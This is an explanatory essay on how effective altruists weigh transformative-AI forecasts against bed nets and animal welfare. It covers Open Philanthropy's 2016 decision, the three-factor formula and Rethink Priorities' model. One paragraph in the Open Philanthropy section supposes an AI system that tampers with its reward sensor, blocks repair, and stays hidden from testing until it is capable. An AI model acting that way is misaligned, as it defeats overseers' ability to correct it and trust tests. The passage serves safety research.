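# How effective altruists use transformative-AI scenarios to set priorities

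## The question and how priorities are compared

A donor who wants to do as much good as possible with a sum of money might buy bed nets against malaria, pay for campaigns to get hens out of cages, fund defences against pandemics, or support work on making advanced AI safe. Effective altruism is the practice of trying to work out which of these does the most good and then acting on the answer. The name also refers to the movement of donors, researchers and charities built around this practice. Its members call the comparison of whole problem areas cause prioritisation. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024), a talk on work by the research group Rethink Priorities, described it as research into which causes offer the most benefit for an extra investment.

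AI complicates the comparison because it may change what all four gifts achieve. A campaign that would win better laws for hens in 2040 is worth little if AI has remade farming by then. AI could also change which health spending does the most good. *Neartermists should consider AI timelines in their spending decisions*, a forum post addressed to people who favour help in the near term, suggests the possibility of buying cheaper bed nets that stop working after a year. These might be a good buy if a benign superintelligence were about to arrive and keep people alive from then on, though the post presents this as speculation and doesn't examine actual costs.

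A biologist who has signed a pledge to give to charity makes a blunter argument in *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines*. If superintelligence comes soon, the biologist either won't be around to help anyone in 2040, because it went horribly, or will find that nobody needs the help that badly, because it went wonderfully. Both outcomes favour giving to global health now. This is a decent argument about when to give, provided the two extremes cover most of what could happen, but it is a much weaker argument for choosing global health over the other three options.

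It is unclear how many funders reason this way. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026), a grantmaker for alternatives to animal protein, thought that colleagues outside AI were not acting as if they had taken such scenarios into account. Conrad was only about 70% confident in some version of the thesis.

### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He was writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Because the short definition leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed one, which AI can meet in any of these ways:

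- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Transformative AI (TAI) is a looser idea than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karnofsky cited as being able to perform any intellectual task a human can. A system that sped up a few important sciences might count as TAI even if it failed at many things people find easy. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that by "transformative" it meant an extremely large change, larger than what people ordinarily mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

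A person's timelines are a probability distribution over when TAI, AGI or some other stated milestone arrives, and "short" timelines put much of the probability within a few years. The milestone varies between forecasts. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the date when AI can do all of AI research and development. Conrad's forecast, at least a 50% chance within one to six years, is for AGI or TAI. A scenario is more specific than a date. It describes a course of AI development, with a date, a speed and an outcome, and someone can assign it a probability.

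### The three-factor formula

A donor wants to know how much good an extra dollar would do. Nobody can observe that directly for something like pandemic defence, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into three ratios. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, applies the same method to an extra year of work.

| Factor | Ratio | In plain words |
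|---|---|---|
| Importance, or scale | good done ÷ % of the problem solved | How much better would the world be without this problem? |
| Tractability, or solvability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources | How much of it would a doubling of effort solve? |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar | How little do others already spend on it? |

When the three ratios are multiplied, "% of the problem solved" cancels between the first and second, and "% increase in resources" cancels between the second and third, leaving good done per extra dollar.

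Suppose solving a problem would yield 1,000,000 units of good, the world spends $10 million a year on it, and doubling that spending would solve a tenth of it. Each per cent of the problem solved is worth 10,000 units. Each per cent of extra spending solves about 0.1 per cent of the problem. One extra dollar increases spending by 0.00001 per cent. Multiplying these three figures gives 0.01 units of good per dollar, or one unit for every $100.

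Neglectedness matters because returns diminish as the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of effort solves about the same amount. If so, a dollar added to a $10 million field does ten times as much as a dollar added to an otherwise identical $100 million field. To illustrate how enormously funding can differ between problems, 80,000 Hours says the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming.

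Comparing bed nets with AI also requires a common unit, which involves many judgement calls. In its table of equivalents, 80,000 Hours treats a 1% cut in the risk of extinction as worth the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year, or as ending extreme poverty. It calls such equivalences extremely uncertain and very sensitive to a person's values, so a donor who cares mainly about people alive today will want different ones.

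80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem should rank above another only when their scores differ by a factor of about 100. Some raw scores differ by a factor of 10,000, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large. Scores also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. "Malaria" will look better than "global health" because malaria is one of the more promising parts of global health.

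The forum post *Against neglectedness* objects that the three-factor formula doesn't apply where progress does little or no good until everything comes together at the end. This seems a serious problem for research, where half a solution may be worth nothing. By convention, 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction, which turns "share of the problem solved" into "chance of solving it". Cotton-Barratt (2014) gave this approach some mathematical support in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. He modelled research problems whose difficulty nobody knows in advance and derived a formula for expected benefit per dollar that closely resembles the three-factor one.

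Suppose the total effort needed is as likely to fall between $10 million and $20 million as between $20 million and $40 million, and so on for each doubling across some range. Then each doubling of effort within that range adds the same chance of success, even though the benefit arrives all at once. The objection still holds where a funder has good reason to think the total needed is far more than the money available.

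Neglectedness is based on current spending, and 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to handle problems that will attract far more effort later. This gap matters more for AI than for malaria. Forethought expects the risk of losing control of AI to attract far more effort if TAI takes longer to arrive, because governments and philanthropists will have had more time to notice the risk and spend money on it. The factors used to compare priorities therefore depend on which scenario comes true.

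### Adding scenarios

The usual way to handle this is to calculate an expected value. For each scenario, multiply its probability by the good the project would do there, then add the results:

expected good = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × good done in that scenario)

Clatterbuck sets out the same steps and adds that the probabilities should be the ones that hold if the donor acts. This hardly matters for bed nets, because buying them won't change when TAI arrives or how it goes. But for work meant to prevent a catastrophe, the whole benefit comes from changing those probabilities.

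A small example shows how a forecast can decide a grant. Project A does 10 units of good if TAI comes within ten years and 1 unit otherwise. Project B does 3 units either way. If *p* is the probability of TAI within ten years, A's expected good is

10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*

and this exceeds 3 once *p* is above 2/9, or about 22%. Two donors who agree on every fact about the projects, but who put *p* at 15% and 30%, should fund different ones.

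Such a calculation should include TAI's effect on both projects. Suppose that its arrival also reduces what B achieves from 3 units to 1. B's expected good becomes 3 − 2*p*, and A now has the higher expected good once *p* exceeds 2/11, about 18%.

Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a resource if a given scenario comes true, before weighting by that scenario's probability. In the example, money given to A has a leverage of 10 in the early scenario and 1 in the late one. Separating leverage from probability helps because someone can think short timelines are unlikely and still think that work aimed at them has high leverage.

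### When extreme outcomes take over

If A's payoff in the early scenario rises from 10 units to 1,000, the threshold falls from 22% to about 0.2%. A tail outcome, meaning one at the very good or very bad extreme of the range, can dominate an expected value in this way even when it is unlikely. Human extinction is the usual example. Others are permanent rule by a few, suffering on a vast scale and, at the good end, lasting abundance.

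Karnofsky thought it productive to look for such cases deliberately, by asking of any cause "What's the highest imaginable impact here?", even if the scenario is improbable. But the choice of cause then depends on probabilities nobody can check. In the revised example, a donor who puts the probability at 0.1% should fund B and a donor who puts it at 0.5% should fund A, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show which estimate is right.

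Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over the future's value with tails so heavy that the expected value is undefined. One of his models is the Pasadena game, a coin-tossing bet whose payoffs alternate between ever larger gains and losses. Its expected value is an infinite series whose total depends on the order in which the terms are added. If the future is like that, someone whose moral view is to maximise expected total value can't rank any real option above any other. Wilkinson presents this as a dire result for relying on expected value alone.

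Working estimates avoid this by cutting off the upper tail. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) assigns a value of 1 to a future at the 99.99th percentile of what a person thinks possible and treats that as the ceiling. This limits the upper tail by assumption, so it falls short of answering Wilkinson.

### Avoiding takeover, and what comes after

With the ceiling in place, Forethought splits the expected value of the future in two:

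value = (chance of survival × value if we survive) + (chance of not surviving × value if we don't)

"Survival" here means that nothing happens by 2100 that makes a future of near-zero value almost certain. By that definition, the second half of the sum is close to zero, so the value of the future is roughly the chance of survival times the value given survival. Forethought also leaves out any good that happens before 2100, on the longtermist view that almost all expected value comes later, and assumes that nobody can affect survival in later centuries. Leaving out the good that happens before 2100 excludes most of the benefit of bed nets, so a donor who rejects that step has good reason to reject the comparison that follows.

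In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares raising the chance that we survive with improving the future if we do. He uses figures close to his own views, an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, which gains 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 90 points of value at 80% probability, which gains 72%, or 36 times as much. This calculation compares only the importance of the two tasks, and MacAskill thinks the second is probably less tractable.

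The same split works for AI takeover alone, meaning AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes. Write *p* for the chance of avoiding takeover (a different *p* from the one in the funding example) and *v* for the value of the future if we avoid it, so that the future is worth about *p* × *v*. Forethought's 2026 note then defines two ways to do good:

- Takeover impact is the increase in *p* times the default value of *v*. Research that makes AI systems easier to control is meant to work this way.
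- Trajectory impact is the increase in *v* times the default value of *p*. Preventing a coup carried out with AI is one of Forethought's examples.

If *p* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.1, raising *p* by one percentage point adds 0.001 and raising *v* by one point adds 0.008. Preventing takeover is worth more when the future it protects is good, so someone working to prevent takeover also needs a view on everything else that could go wrong. Some projects raise both numbers, which adds a small extra gain equal to the product of the two increases. Forethought counts this gain as trajectory impact.

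Multiplying averages can mislead, though, because the risk of catastrophe and the value of the future tend to be correlated. The 2025 supplement gives the example of a world equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best feasible one; the badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. On average the future is worth 10%. But if a donor's project averts a catastrophe, the probability of being in the badly run world rises to 95%, and the expected value of the rescued future drops to 1.9%, about a fifth of what multiplying the averages implies. The inputs are invented and chosen to make the effect large, and Forethought concedes that the direction of the effect is debatable. The example still shows why each scenario's probability and value should be kept together rather than averaged separately.

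Funders, research groups and advisers can share this arithmetic and still choose differently. They give different probabilities to early TAI and to the ways it might go, and they disagree about how much the outcomes matter, above all about how much future people and animals count. The effect of extra work is often the hardest number to defend, and it depends on who else is working on the problem or soon will be. The wait for results matters more for a project that needs fifteen years than for one that needs two. Some donors will accept a large chance of achieving nothing for a small chance of an enormous gain, while others want better odds of doing some good.

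## Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to prioritise AI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was helping Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give away their fortune. It already funded work on farm animals, pandemics and criminal justice. That May, Karnofsky, who ran it, announced that advanced AI would get more of its senior staff's time than any other cause. He didn't promise that AI would also get the most money, because he wasn't sure he would find anything large to fund. He planned a formal review after about a year.

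He made the case in two posts. The first contains the definition of TAI given above and a forecast of when it might arrive. In the second, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he assessed AI by importance, neglectedness and tractability.

### A forecast of at least 10%

Karnofsky estimated the chance of TAI within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would find a chance of 10% or more, and highly confident that it would find 1% or more. These figures cover only whether TAI would arrive. He expected the consequences of AI to be good on the whole and did not give a probability of catastrophe.

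In the best survey he could find, Müller and Bostrom asked AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. These results fitted his forecast, but he gave them little weight because he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought.

He relied more on three friends who did AI research: Dario Amodei (who now heads the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other researchers, they listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do but AI couldn't yet. The list wasn't especially long, many of the problems looked as if they might share a solution, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's views suggested a probability of 10% or more.

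Outsiders could check little of the evidence because most of it came from private conversations, and Karnofsky said he didn't expect it to convince readers. He also worried about an echo chamber, since he had met his three main advisers through effective altruism and GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. To counter this, he asked for 35 conversations with other AI researchers and had held 25 by the time he wrote. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, but a few prominent researchers he thought were likely to be sceptical had declined to talk, so the researchers he spoke to were probably less sceptical than the field as a whole.

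### Scoring the cause

Karnofsky judged AI on the three factors without scoring them. He thought AI was an outlier in importance. He was mainly concerned that someone might misuse a very powerful technology that AI had helped to create, or that a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways its designers didn't foresee. He gave lower priority to unemployment and inequality, which he expected to develop gradually and do less extreme damage.

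On neglectedness, he found a large and growing field of AI research but only a few organisations working to reduce the risks, most of them connected to effective altruism. Academic researchers had little professional incentive to join them. Elon Musk was the only private funder he knew of on a similar scale. Musk had paid for most of a grant programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and was now concentrating on OpenAI, which was a non-profit research company at the time.

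Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. TAI might be more than 100 years away, and research on such a distant technology could easily be futile. He had changed his mind for two reasons. First, if TAI arrived within 20 years, it would be more likely to resemble the AI of 2016, so work on current methods would be more likely to be relevant. The forecast therefore made the cause look more tractable as well as more important. Second, his advisers had persuaded him that researchers could start on some problems straight away.

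In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns to behave in whatever way earns the most reward. A system trained on a video game can raise its reward only by playing well. A more capable system acting in the world might discover that it could tamper with the sensor that measures its reward and then stop anyone from repairing it. Tests might miss this behaviour, because it would appear only once the system was clever enough and had enough access to carry it out. Long before anyone built such a system, researchers could look for designs that avoid the problem.

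Karnofsky also thought that grants would help a field to grow, which would be useful even if the research they funded led nowhere. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, now the funder's chief executive, gives some evidence for this. It describes a $250,000 grant made in 2019 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The programme's first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. These are the programme's own figures, and Berger discloses that his wife works there. They show that grants could enlarge the field, though a larger field doesn't necessarily reduce the risk.

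### Why 10% was enough

Suppose a cause matters only if TAI arrives within 20 years, and the chance of that is 10%. To be the better choice, it must do more than ten times as much good in that scenario as a rival cause would do for certain. At a more conservative 1%, it must do more than a hundred times as much. Karnofsky believed the stakes more than made up for the tenfold discount. The boldest changes to US policy he had looked at might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, whereas TAI could change civilisation permanently.

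He also considered 20 years a short time for a philanthropist, because new fields take so long to grow. Without the forecast he would still have made AI a focus area, but at a lower priority.

This argument has a gap, because large stakes don't guarantee that a grant does much good. Suppose there is a 10% chance of TAI, a 10% chance that it kills everyone if it arrives, and a set of grants that cuts the second risk by a thousandth of its size. The grants lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which saves about 80,000 lives in expectation if eight billion people are alive. If they cut the risk by only a millionth, they save 80. These inputs are invented, but someone could accept Karnofsky's 10% and still prefer bed nets because they think grants would reduce the risk very little. Karnofsky didn't try to estimate the size of that reduction.

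He had earlier warned against "Pascal's Mugging", the argument that people should act on a tiny, made-up probability because the payoff is enormous. He said his 10% was different because it came from an investigation that could have reached a different conclusion, for instance if the list of open problems had turned out longer and more varied. He also felt able to tell 10% from lower probabilities. For example, he gave a chance of 5% or less to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. This is a fair defence of the forecast, but it doesn't help much in estimating the chance that a grant would reduce the risk, for which he had far less evidence.

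### Testing the forecast

Open Philanthropy's own researchers later tried to give the forecast a firmer basis. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. She assumed that running such a model would take about as much computation as a human brain performs, which she also had to estimate. Training takes far more, and she considered several ways of estimating how much. One used the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, another used all the computation performed by nervous systems over the course of evolution, and others used the way neural networks' training needs grow with their size. She weighted these estimates by how plausible she found them, then projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make the training feasible. The weights are a matter of judgement,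 and the projected date depends heavily on them. Cotra later moved her own forecast earlier.

Tom Davidson examined whether standard economic growth models allow AI to make growth keep speeding up. More output can pay for more machines and research, but in a modern economy it doesn't produce many more people, which limits growth. If AI could do nearly all work, including research, extra output could buy more AI workers, whose ideas would raise output again, and growth might keep accelerating. Davidson also considered what might prevent this, such as essential tasks that AI can't do. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky quoted the conclusion that economics gives no good reason to dismiss TAI this century, which removes an objection to the forecast but doesn't indicate when TAI would arrive.

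In another report Davidson asked what probability someone should give to AGI if they knew little beyond how long researchers had been trying and how often comparably ambitious projects succeed. He later built a model of how quickly AI might go from doing part of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it, in which automating some of the work speeds up research on automating the rest. These reports have an obvious weakness as a test of Karnofsky's forecast, because their writers worked for the organisation that had already acted on it.

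Events so far suggest that 10% was, if anything, too low. Berger had mostly worked on global health and policy at the funder, and at first he doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In March 2026 he wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He cited tests by METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, and noted that new models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most experts and professional forecasters had predicted. He added that bubbles also form when people expect a trend to continue because it has continued so far.

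Karnofsky's 20-year forecast runs until 2036, and no AI system has yet clearly met his definition of transformative AI. A single outcome can't show whether "at least 10%" was right, because either result is compatible with a 10% chance. AI progress since 2016 is better evidence, and it gives no reason to think he should have waited to prioritise AI.

### Dividing the money among worldviews

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains why the funder kept paying for other work even though the stakes in AI seemed so high. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. One worldview might include the belief that chickens matter, and another the belief that most of the good we can do lies in the far future. Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

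His example compares bed nets with campaigns for caged hens. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, could prevent the loss of one year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life, at a cent each. The campaigns are then 10,000 times as good as bed nets to a donor who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a person's, and worth nothing to one who thinks hens don't matter. The two options are unlikely to be about equally good, so a funder that always backs its best guess will give everything to one of them.

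Suppose instead that a funder with $100 million a year sets aside $50 million for AI, $30 million for health and $20 million for animals. Grants then compete only within their own area, so if a new forecast doubles the calculated value of AI work, the health and animal budgets stay the same. Even if the case for AI is right, spending only half the money on it may not lose half the good. Karnofsky roughly guessed that in causes like AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. If that holds throughout the range, halving the AI budget loses only about a fifth of the good it does.

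Karnofsky used the same guess in a more general example, in which one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others. An equal share of the money does 1 unit of good in each of the nine and 5 units in the best, for a total of 14. Putting everything into the best one gives it ten times the money, which by his guess does twice the good, or 10 units. An even split does more good as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepted that the argument for splitting fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. The people who care most about the far future believe this about AI, so the argument won't persuade them. He thought the gap was smaller, because he doubted the whole method of calculation enough to treat the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable.

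He offered other reasons that don't depend on the gap. If people with different values had to agree on a rule before knowing which of them would be rich, they might well agree that the rich one should give something to everybody's causes. Working in several areas also lets a funder change direction later without starting from nothing. And a funder may never find out whether its judgement is any good if it makes only one long-shot bet, but with ten it can hope for a success or two. He thought all this applied only to large funders, not to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

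The charge that the split is arbitrary is largely true. In 2016 Karnofsky admitted that he had no detailed framework for dividing the money and hadn't worked out which worldviews the funder found most compelling. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing capital into "buckets" for different worldviews, sized by how likely each worldview is to be right, how much is at stake if it is, and what fairness between worldviews requires. That is more orderly, but the three considerations can conflict, since the amount at stake favours AI and fairness favours a more even split. The funder also has to decide what counts as one worldview. If AI, health and animals each get a third, the funder can raise health's share to a half by treating saving lives and raising incomes as two worldviews.

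Short timelines also make the buckets harder to separate. In 2016 a donor could say that AI belonged to people who cared about the far future and bed nets to people who cared about those alive today. But anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone within ten years has reason to fund AI safety for the sake of people alive today, so both buckets favour the same grants. Still, giving everything to the option with the highest expected value is arbitrary too, because the whole budget then depends on numbers like the invented ones above. Openly using judgement to set each bucket's share at least limits the damage if one of those numbers is badly wrong.

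### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's first AI grants were small. In August 2015 it gave the Future of Life Institute $1.2 million to help pay for a round of research grants chosen by a panel of experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. By October 2016 it had given about $7.5 million for work on AI risk. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that $5.5 million of this went to a new centre at Berkeley led by the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

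Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, according to Forbes India. That was about four times as much as all of Open Philanthropy's earlier AI grants combined. People still dispute whether the grant helped safety. OpenAI's backers had already committed $1 billion, so the lab was hardly neglected and the money itself probably made little difference. The better argument for the grant is that it gave a funder worried about AI risk some say in how a leading lab behaved, because Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

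The argument against the grant is that a safety funder's support gave credibility to OpenAI, which went on to compete hard to build more powerful systems. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that a race between institutions could make accidents more likely. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and its non-profit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million, according to tax filings cited in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Musk later sued, claiming that the company had betrayed its mission for profit.

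The fall in spending is weak evidence about safety, since an accounting expert told WTOP News that tax forms capture OpenAI's activities poorly. The non-profit also still controls the company. It owns a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, and plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, partly to make society more resilient to AI, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the grant. Since the case for the grant depends on influence, its defenders need to point to decisions that were safer because Karnofsky was on the board.

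Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. The couple moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, into a non-profit vehicle, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Forbes India reported that neither they nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI.

Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy has called itself since November 2025, now spends on a different scale. These are its own figures, from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*:

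| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million to the AI work in the first row, slightly more than in all of 2025. It directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, about a third of it to this work. According to an analysis quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, AI safety received about 12% of the funder's giving from 2017 to 2024. The two calculations may not count the same grants, but the share has clearly risen.

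Funding for health has also grown. The funder directed $87 million to charities recommended by GiveWell in 2024, according to Open Philanthropy (2025). For 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million and later raised this to $1 billion, a "one-off surge" that it linked to expected growth in other philanthropy. GiveWell's grants from all donors totalled $418 million in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving says it is also significantly increasing its giving to farm animal welfare this year.

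These sums put Karnofsky's assumption about diminishing returns in doubt. In 2016 he thought that AI risk could absorb tens of millions of dollars a year over the following decade before extra money did much less good. The funder is now on course to spend over ten times that, and says its main constraint is staff time. The field has grown, partly because of the funder's grants, and can use far more money than before. That weakens the case for holding AI to a fixed share. The funder has rarely had to confront this question directly so far, because nearly all its funds have bigger budgets in 2026, although Berger acknowledged that some decisions still move money from one worldview to another.

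## Rethink Priorities' model: extinction risk against proven charities

Karnofsky made AI a priority without estimating how much a grant would reduce the risk. In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that requires such an estimate. The model compares projects in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks by converting their effects into years of healthy human life, or the equivalent for animals, per $1,000 spent.

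### What goes into the model

For health charities, Rethink Priorities started from existing estimates such as GiveWell's and put a range around each. For farm animals, the inputs include how many animals a project reaches, how much it improves their lives and what it costs. The model then scales the result down by the chance that the species is sentient and by its "welfare range", an estimate of how intense its pleasures and pains can be compared with a person's.

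A project to reduce the risk of extinction needs other inputs:

- the chance that it has any effect at all
- the chance that it backfires and raises the risk
- how far it lowers the risk if it works, or raises it if it backfires
- how many people will live if humanity survives, which depends on how long humanity lasts and how far it spreads
- what it costs

Efforts to reduce AI risk could backfire, and the model's default settings include a significant chance that they do. For example, a pause in AI development might let less scrupulous developers get ahead.

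Clatterbuck described a cautious example from a companion study by Laura Duffy, also of Rethink Priorities. A project has a 20% chance of having any effect and, if it does, a 55% chance that the effect is good. This gives it an 11% chance of helping, a 9% chance of backfiring and an 80% chance of doing nothing. Suppose success would cut the risk of extinction by 3 basis points for every $1 billion spent (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), and backfiring would raise it by half as much. The expected cut is

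0.11 × 3 − 0.09 × 1.5 = 0.195 basis points per $1 billion

If backfiring would raise the risk by the full 3 points, the expected cut drops to 0.06, less than a third as much.

### The simulations

Users enter a range for each uncertain input. The software draws 150,000 sets of values from those ranges and calculates a result for each. It also randomly determines whether the project succeeds, so in most samples a risk-reduction project achieves nothing, either because no catastrophe was coming or because one happened anyway. In a few samples the project saves humanity, and in a few others it causes human extinction.

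Rethink Priorities assumed that a project changes the risk for only a few decades, so most of its value comes from what happens afterward if humanity survives. By default, the model stops counting after 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. Users can choose a longer period, in which people settle other star systems at a constant speed in every direction, so doubling the time gives them eight times the volume of space. The results of these longer runs depend far more on the speed of settlement and the date of extinction than on anything else, and there is little evidence about either.

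The choice of 1,000 years is hard to defend. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* objected that this period was much too short for a longtermist and several times too long for someone who cares about the next few generations. Still, a cutoff limits the influence of distant forecasts. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* summarises another part of the same research, which estimated how quickly uncertainty grows with time and showed why a forecaster might give less and less weight to later effects.

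Reducing extinction risk had the highest expected value over the long term on inputs that Rethink Priorities found plausible. The best animal projects came well ahead of the leading health charities. But when the model included a long future, the average for a risk-reduction project swung between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 samples to the next, and it stabilized only after billions of samples. This happens because the average depends on very rare samples. If a project saves humanity in one sample out of a million, about six runs in seven will contain no such sample, and the rest will have enormous averages.

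The model draws each input independently, so if the inputs are in fact correlated, running more samples won't correct the error. For example, if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would otherwise spread quickly through space, their expected value could become hugely negative. Rethink Priorities didn't claim that this correlation exists, but it described the model as inadequate for settling which cause is best. That seems right, at least for comparisons that include the far future.

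### Counting only people alive now

A donor can avoid most of these problems by ignoring future people. Suppose $100 million cuts extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 (0.001 percentage points), the same cut as in the example about Karnofsky's grants. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of $1,250 each. If the same money buys a cut one hundredth as large, it saves 800 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each.

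In *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, Davis estimates that saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell recommends, costs $3,000 to $5,000. The larger cut in extinction risk is therefore about two to four times as cost-effective as donating to the foundation, and the smaller cut is at least 25 times less cost-effective.

The larger cut equals 1 basis point per $1 billion. According to Clatterbuck, surveys of researchers who work on existential risk typically put an effective project between 0.1 and 10 basis points per $1 billion, or $12,500 to $125 per life. The break-even point with bed nets is within that range, at about 0.25 to 0.4. The cautious project above, at 0.195, costs about $6,400 per life, so it does slightly worse than bed nets. The researchers surveyed also have some reason to be optimistic about their own field.

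Counting lives slightly overstates the value of work on extinction. Malaria mostly kills young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. And if a catastrophe is thirty years away, many people alive today will have died of something else by then.

Duffy's study went a little further and counted the next 120 to 180 years, assuming roughly today's population and quality of life. Some of her estimates, without any adjustment for risk aversion, were:

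| Project | Healthy years (or equivalent) per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Cutting extinction risk by 0.2 basis points per $1 billion | 13 |
| Bed nets | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens, low welfare range | 73 |
| Cutting extinction risk by 1.6 basis points per $1 billion | 188 |
| Cutting extinction risk by 7.2 basis points per $1 billion | 844 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens, Rethink Priorities' welfare range | 1,132 |
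| Cutting extinction risk by 567 basis points per $1 billion | 67,125 |

Duffy thought the last row very implausible. Without it, work to reduce extinction risk ranges from slightly worse than bed nets to about 44 times as good, so it lacks the astronomical advantage that many people expect.

The result for hens depends on how much a hen's suffering counts. Rethink Priorities' mean estimate of a hen's welfare range is 29% of a person's, assuming hens are sentient, while the low version uses 1% to 4%. The comparison is also inconsistent, because Duffy counted animals when valuing the hen campaigns but not when valuing human survival. For a donor who gives hens that much weight, the value of human survival also depends on how many hens people would go on to farm.

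### Adding risk aversion

All these figures are averages, and a donor might reasonably care about more than the average. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes three attitudes:

- Avoiding the worst means giving extra weight to preventing the worst states of the world, or making them less bad.
- Difference-making risk aversion means disliking the prospect that your own action does no good or causes harm.
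- Ambiguity aversion means disliking bets where you don't know the probabilities.

The researchers used two formal theories to model these attitudes. One of them, risk-weighted expected utility, replaces the probability of the better outcome with a smaller number. For a bet with two outcomes,

value = worse outcome + *w*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome. A risk-neutral donor uses *w*(*p*) = *p*. To see what risk aversion does, take *w*(*p*) = *p*².

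Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival, and a donor who wants to avoid the worst outcome weights a survival chance of *p* as *p*². Raising *p* by a small amount *d* raises *p*² by about 2*pd*, or 1.8*d*. The donor therefore values this work 1.8 times as highly as a risk-neutral donor would, while both value a small but certain benefit equally.

A donor can also apply the same formula to the difference they make. A project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving humanity then gets a weight of 1 in 10 billion, so its value falls by a factor of 100,000. Bed nets, which are almost certain to do some good, lose very little value. Two donors who both call themselves cautious can therefore disagree more about where to give than they would if neither were cautious.

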